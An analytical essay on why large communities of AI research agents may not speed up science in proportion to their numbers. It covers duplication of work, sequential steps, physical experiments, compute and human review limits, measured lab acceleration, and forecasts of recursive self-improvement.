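OpenAI's 10,000 agents took 88 hours to produce the Navier–Stokes proof. With 100,000 agents, some of the extra agents would have repeated one another's work and others would have had to wait for results they needed, so the proof would not necessarily have taken a tenth of the time. To predict when an agent community might overtake human science, a forecaster has to estimate how much a given number of systems speeds up research. Depending on the assumptions, 10,000 systems can speed it up 10,000 times or only ten.

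### Researchers who duplicate one another's work

Most forecasters start from growth models by the economist Charles Jones, in which L researchers count as L^λ, where λ (lambda) is at most 1. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Lower values account for duplicated work. At λ = 0.5, for example, 10,000 systems count as 100. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second factory doubles output, while a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing.

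Forecasters of AI progress often set λ at about 0.7, the value in Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff. At that value, each doubling of the number of researchers raises research effort by 62%. A lower value, 0.4, seems to come from studies of software engineering and gives only 32%.

Economic history provides limited evidence about λ. Suppose that the growth rate of a technology A is proportional to L^λ/A^β, where L is the number of researchers and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If A grows steadily at rate a while L grows at rate b, then λb = βa. The two growth rates therefore determine only the ratio λ/β, which equals a/b. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.8 would show the same steady growth rates as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4. Yet if the number of researchers suddenly rose 10,000-fold, progress would at first become 10,000 times faster in the first field and 100 times faster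 in the second.

The ratio λ/β does help answer a different question, which is whether AI that improves AI software would make progress accelerate. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A, and growth speeds up only if λ/β is above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* bases its forecast on this condition. Forethought's earlier *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from empirical evidence that the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. That conclusion about acceleration doesn't establish how much faster a thousand systems work than one.

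### Whether human estimates apply to copies

The usual values of λ describe people, and copies of one model differ from people in ways that both raise and lower λ. Trammell thinks agents may be much easier to coordinate than people because they start with the same knowledge and can share complete records. They also won't leave to found a competitor. But copies share their biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers may eventually build AI teams that are more varied than human ones.

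If λ were the same for agents and people, a thousand agents that each worked as well as a person would match a thousand people, whatever the value of λ. If agents duplicate each other's work more than people do, their λ is lower and the number needed climbs steeply. With λ = 0.7, a thousand people do as much as 126 would if none of their work overlapped. Matching them would take about 16,000 equally good agents with λ = 0.5, or 178,000 with λ = 0.4.

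Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a scenario in which a thousand copies of a human-level system multiply tenfold each year. After five years there would be 100 million, sharing what they learned and thinking a hundred times faster than people. The paper argues that this population would amount to a superintelligence even if no copy became more capable. At λ = 0.5, however, so much of their work would overlap that the 100 million would count as only 10,000. Their extra speed would not be discounted in this way, because an agent that thinks faster does not duplicate anyone's work.

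Trammell doubts that any fixed value of λ can hold for such numbers, since L^λ grows without limit as L does. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling set by "parallelization technology", his term for the tools for dividing work and combining the results. Better software for coordinating agents would raise the ceiling, as would an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once.

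The outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the standard forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress still becomes explosive, but later. If it rises even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

Almost no one has measured the point at which adding more agents stops helping. Trammell proposes finding it by giving larger and larger populations of agents the same problem for a fixed time. In the closest existing test, by Gao and colleagues, nine agents did no better than two at improving a small language model. But they fixed the number of experiments, so the test could not show how much time the larger team might have saved.

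### Steps that must wait for one another

Amdahl's law, from computer science, describes a different limit. If a fraction s of a job must be done in sequence and N workers share the rest, the job speeds up by a factor of 1/(s + (1 − s)/N). When a tenth of the work is sequential, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold, however many workers are added. The table compares this with the values of λ above.

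| Number of systems | Effort at λ = 0.7 | Effort at λ = 0.5 | Effort at λ = 0.4 | Speed-up if a tenth of the work is sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 25 | 10 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 631 | 100 | 40 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 15,849 | 1,000 | 251 | 10.0 |

Amdahl's law gives a larger gain than any of these values of λ with ten systems, but a far smaller one with a million. Under Amdahl's law, going from 100 systems to a million adds almost nothing.

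Amdahl's law applies to a single job, though. A community can run a thousand projects at once, and the sequential part of one does not delay the others. The same limit applies when one project needs another's result, as when OpenAI's agents needed the Euler solution before they could make progress on Navier–Stokes.

Training an AI model is sequential work, because each update starts from the result of the one before. More chips allow more training runs side by side, but only technical advances, such as faster chips, can shorten a run that already uses its chips well. A community could not skip the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that just storing every possible version of a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

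### Experiments in the physical world

In the laboratory sciences, much of the sequential work happens outside any computer. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model scientific productivity as the product of four terms, one each for generating questions, generating ideas, designing something to test, and testing it. A tenfold improvement at any stage therefore raises output tenfold, even if testing gets no faster. This is reasonable if AI makes each test more worthwhile by choosing better candidates, but it overstates the gain if AI only adds candidates for a laboratory that was already at capacity.

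In models with "weak links", the slowest tasks limit total output. Agrawal and colleagues cite one by Jones and Tonetti in which automation raises economic output only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% after 40. They also cite Jones's estimate that automating all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by just 50%. Amdahl's law gives the same result if the other two-thirds of the work is unchanged, since 1/(2/3) = 1.5. These figures are for the whole economy, but the purely cognitive share of science may be much larger, especially in mathematics.

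Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. For research to go ten times as fast, the steps that agents cannot speed up, such as growing cells and following patients, would have to take up no more than a tenth of the total time research takes now. Otherwise, agents would have to choose experiments so well that many became unnecessary. If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those are trials, agents that did all the other work instantly would deliver it about 1.7 times as fast. A community could still develop more drugs at once if it had enough laboratories and volunteers.

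### Computing for experiments

Agents that experiment only on computers don't have to wait for laboratories, but they need chips both to think and to run their experiments. How much this limits them depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Suppose thinking T and experimental computing C both start at 1, and thinking then increases 10,000 times while experimental computing stays the same. If research effort is √(TC), it increases 100 times. If it is 2/(1/T + 1/C), it slightly less than doubles. Forecasters disagree about which formula is closer to the truth.

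OpenAI's researchers value both agents and computing highly. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a survey in which the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing to keep the best coding agents for three months. In answer to a separate question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's members to keep them. Agents also compete with experiments for money. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month.

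Better judgement helps a community that is short of chips, whereas extra copies would only wait to use them. Claude Opus 5.5's efficiency on TasteVal, for example, is more useful to such a community than a thousand additional agents.

### More results than people can check

People may also be unable to keep up with what the agents produce. Gusev and Bernal Neira had this problem in the summer and autumn of 2026, using one computer and $800 a month in subscriptions. They estimate that the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000 at metered prices. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, a collection of papers, and instructions to make important progress and not to stop, but no scientific ideas. An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result.

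Within weeks the agents had produced enough material for 45 papers on optimization, thermodynamics, transport theory and the clumping of particles, including 22 complete drafts. They also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments in catalysis, but nobody has carried any of them out. Most of the claimed advances are small. A few are more ambitious, such as disproofs of published conjectures, one of which was checked in the proof assistant Lean.

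Checking these 53 items at three working days each would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months. Gusev and Bernal Neira think this estimate is more likely too low than too high. By late September they had checked only part of the material and had found no major scientific error in that part. They had not yet confirmed that the statements proved in Lean matched the claims in the drafts, and they warn that their partial check does not show how much of the rest is sound.

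The agents caught serious errors themselves. They had built a program to certify lower bounds for optimization problems and reported success on 269 of 289 test models. A later agent found that the checker was accepting invalid steps. After repairs, only 188 of the old bounds survived, and a new attempt certified 203. Agents found every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of in the material. But nobody independently reviewed the same work, so it is unclear what the agents missed. Tests of automated reviewers suggest that they missed something.

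If producing the 53 items took four weeks, eight people would have to review full-time to keep up. Doubling the number of agents would then double the backlog without increasing the amount of work checked. Human review would still allow a large gain, however. Someone who publishes four papers a year spends about 60 working days on each. If agents did everything except three days of checking per paper, the same person could check 80 papers a year. Human review would therefore cap the gain at about twentyfold, or less if many papers failed or needed a longer look.

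Other projects suggest that many results fail. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a screening of 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which produced 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 graded, 63 were correct and only 13 were meaningful. In another project, automated grading selected 77 results from about 6,500 candidate problems. Experts reviewed only 15 of them, and one result was already known.

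Checking already takes up some of the time that AI saves. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 American and British scientists, and 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Someone who saves ten hours and spends three checking still gains seven, so these scientists may well be benefiting. The survey covers people using AI as an assistant, so it provides little evidence about communities of systems that produce whole papers unattended.

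Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest that experts check a random sample of the results agents have accepted and publish the error rate. The sample need not grow with the community. If 60 randomly chosen results contain no errors, the error rate is below 5% with about 95% confidence, whether there are a thousand results or a million. At three days per result, the checks would take 180 days of work, which nine people could do in a month. But experts would have to repeat the audit for each new model, and it cannot identify wrong results outside the sample.

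### Whether AI research itself has sped up

AI companies are the best place to look for the combined effect of these limits, because their researchers use more agents than almost anyone and rarely have to wait for a laboratory. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. According to an iXBT article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human involvement, and people remained central to choosing directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training failures.

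The company's index of model capability, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the figures are compatible with no acceleration or a modest one. They are evidence against the idea that handing most of the coding to agents makes progress several times faster.

In late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he still considered human oversight essential. The company had released more models since the October report,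 so that report may be out of date. But neither article gives a measurement, and Kavukcuoglu has an interest in presenting Google as a leader.

Anthropic's progress seems to have accelerated more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

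A doubling would be a large change for any field. But it is small next to the growth in the number of agents, as one would expect if sequential steps, chips and human judgement were holding them back. It also comes from a field where experiments run on computers and tests finish quickly, so the same agents would probably bring smaller gains in chemistry and biology for now. Both companies also measured how fast AI models improve, not how much the rest of science discovers.

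### How long a task agents can finish

METR also measures how much one agent can do alone. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, around the autumn of 2028.

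Agents do less well on everyday research. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore perhaps a tenth of METR's top figure. If that length grew as fast as METR's figure, it would reach a working year about 12 months after METR's did, but Naam argues that it is growing more slowly. Naam estimates that the task length for 80% success is about 16 minutes of human work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

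Part of the gap comes from how people measure the tasks. METR times people with general skills, who may be much slower than specialists, while OpenAI's researchers sometimes give agents requests that are ambiguous or impossible. METR's tasks also favour work that a program can mark, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that agents do much worse when people judge the work as a whole. In the November tests, METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

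A community does not need members that can work alone for a year if somebody can divide the project into shorter tasks, as the agents did with Fermat's Last Theorem. Success half the time is also enough when a program can reject the failures. Time horizons therefore understate what a community can do in mathematics, but they overstate what it can do where nobody can easily check the results.

### Forecasts of dates

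Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told Gladstone AI, for a report published in October 2026, that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over its own development, would begin within 3 to 12 months and could come sooner. They know their own systems better than outsiders do, but they work for companies whose value depends on such expectations. Even if they are right, drug trials would take as long the following year as they do now.

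The influential AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, already looks too early. It forecast that by late 2026 models would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. Naam calculates that it overstates the length of task that agents reliably finish inside AI companies by a factor of more than 100. However, AI 2027 recognised that performance on real work might lag well behind benchmarks, and these task lengths describe what a single model can do, not a community.

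Neither forecast gives a date for a community of agents outdoing human science, and knowing when AI will surpass professionals in every kind of desk work would not establish that date either. That milestone would be delayed if people stayed ahead in a single occupation, even one unrelated to research. But it excludes physical work, so a community of agents could reach it and still depend on people to run its laboratories.
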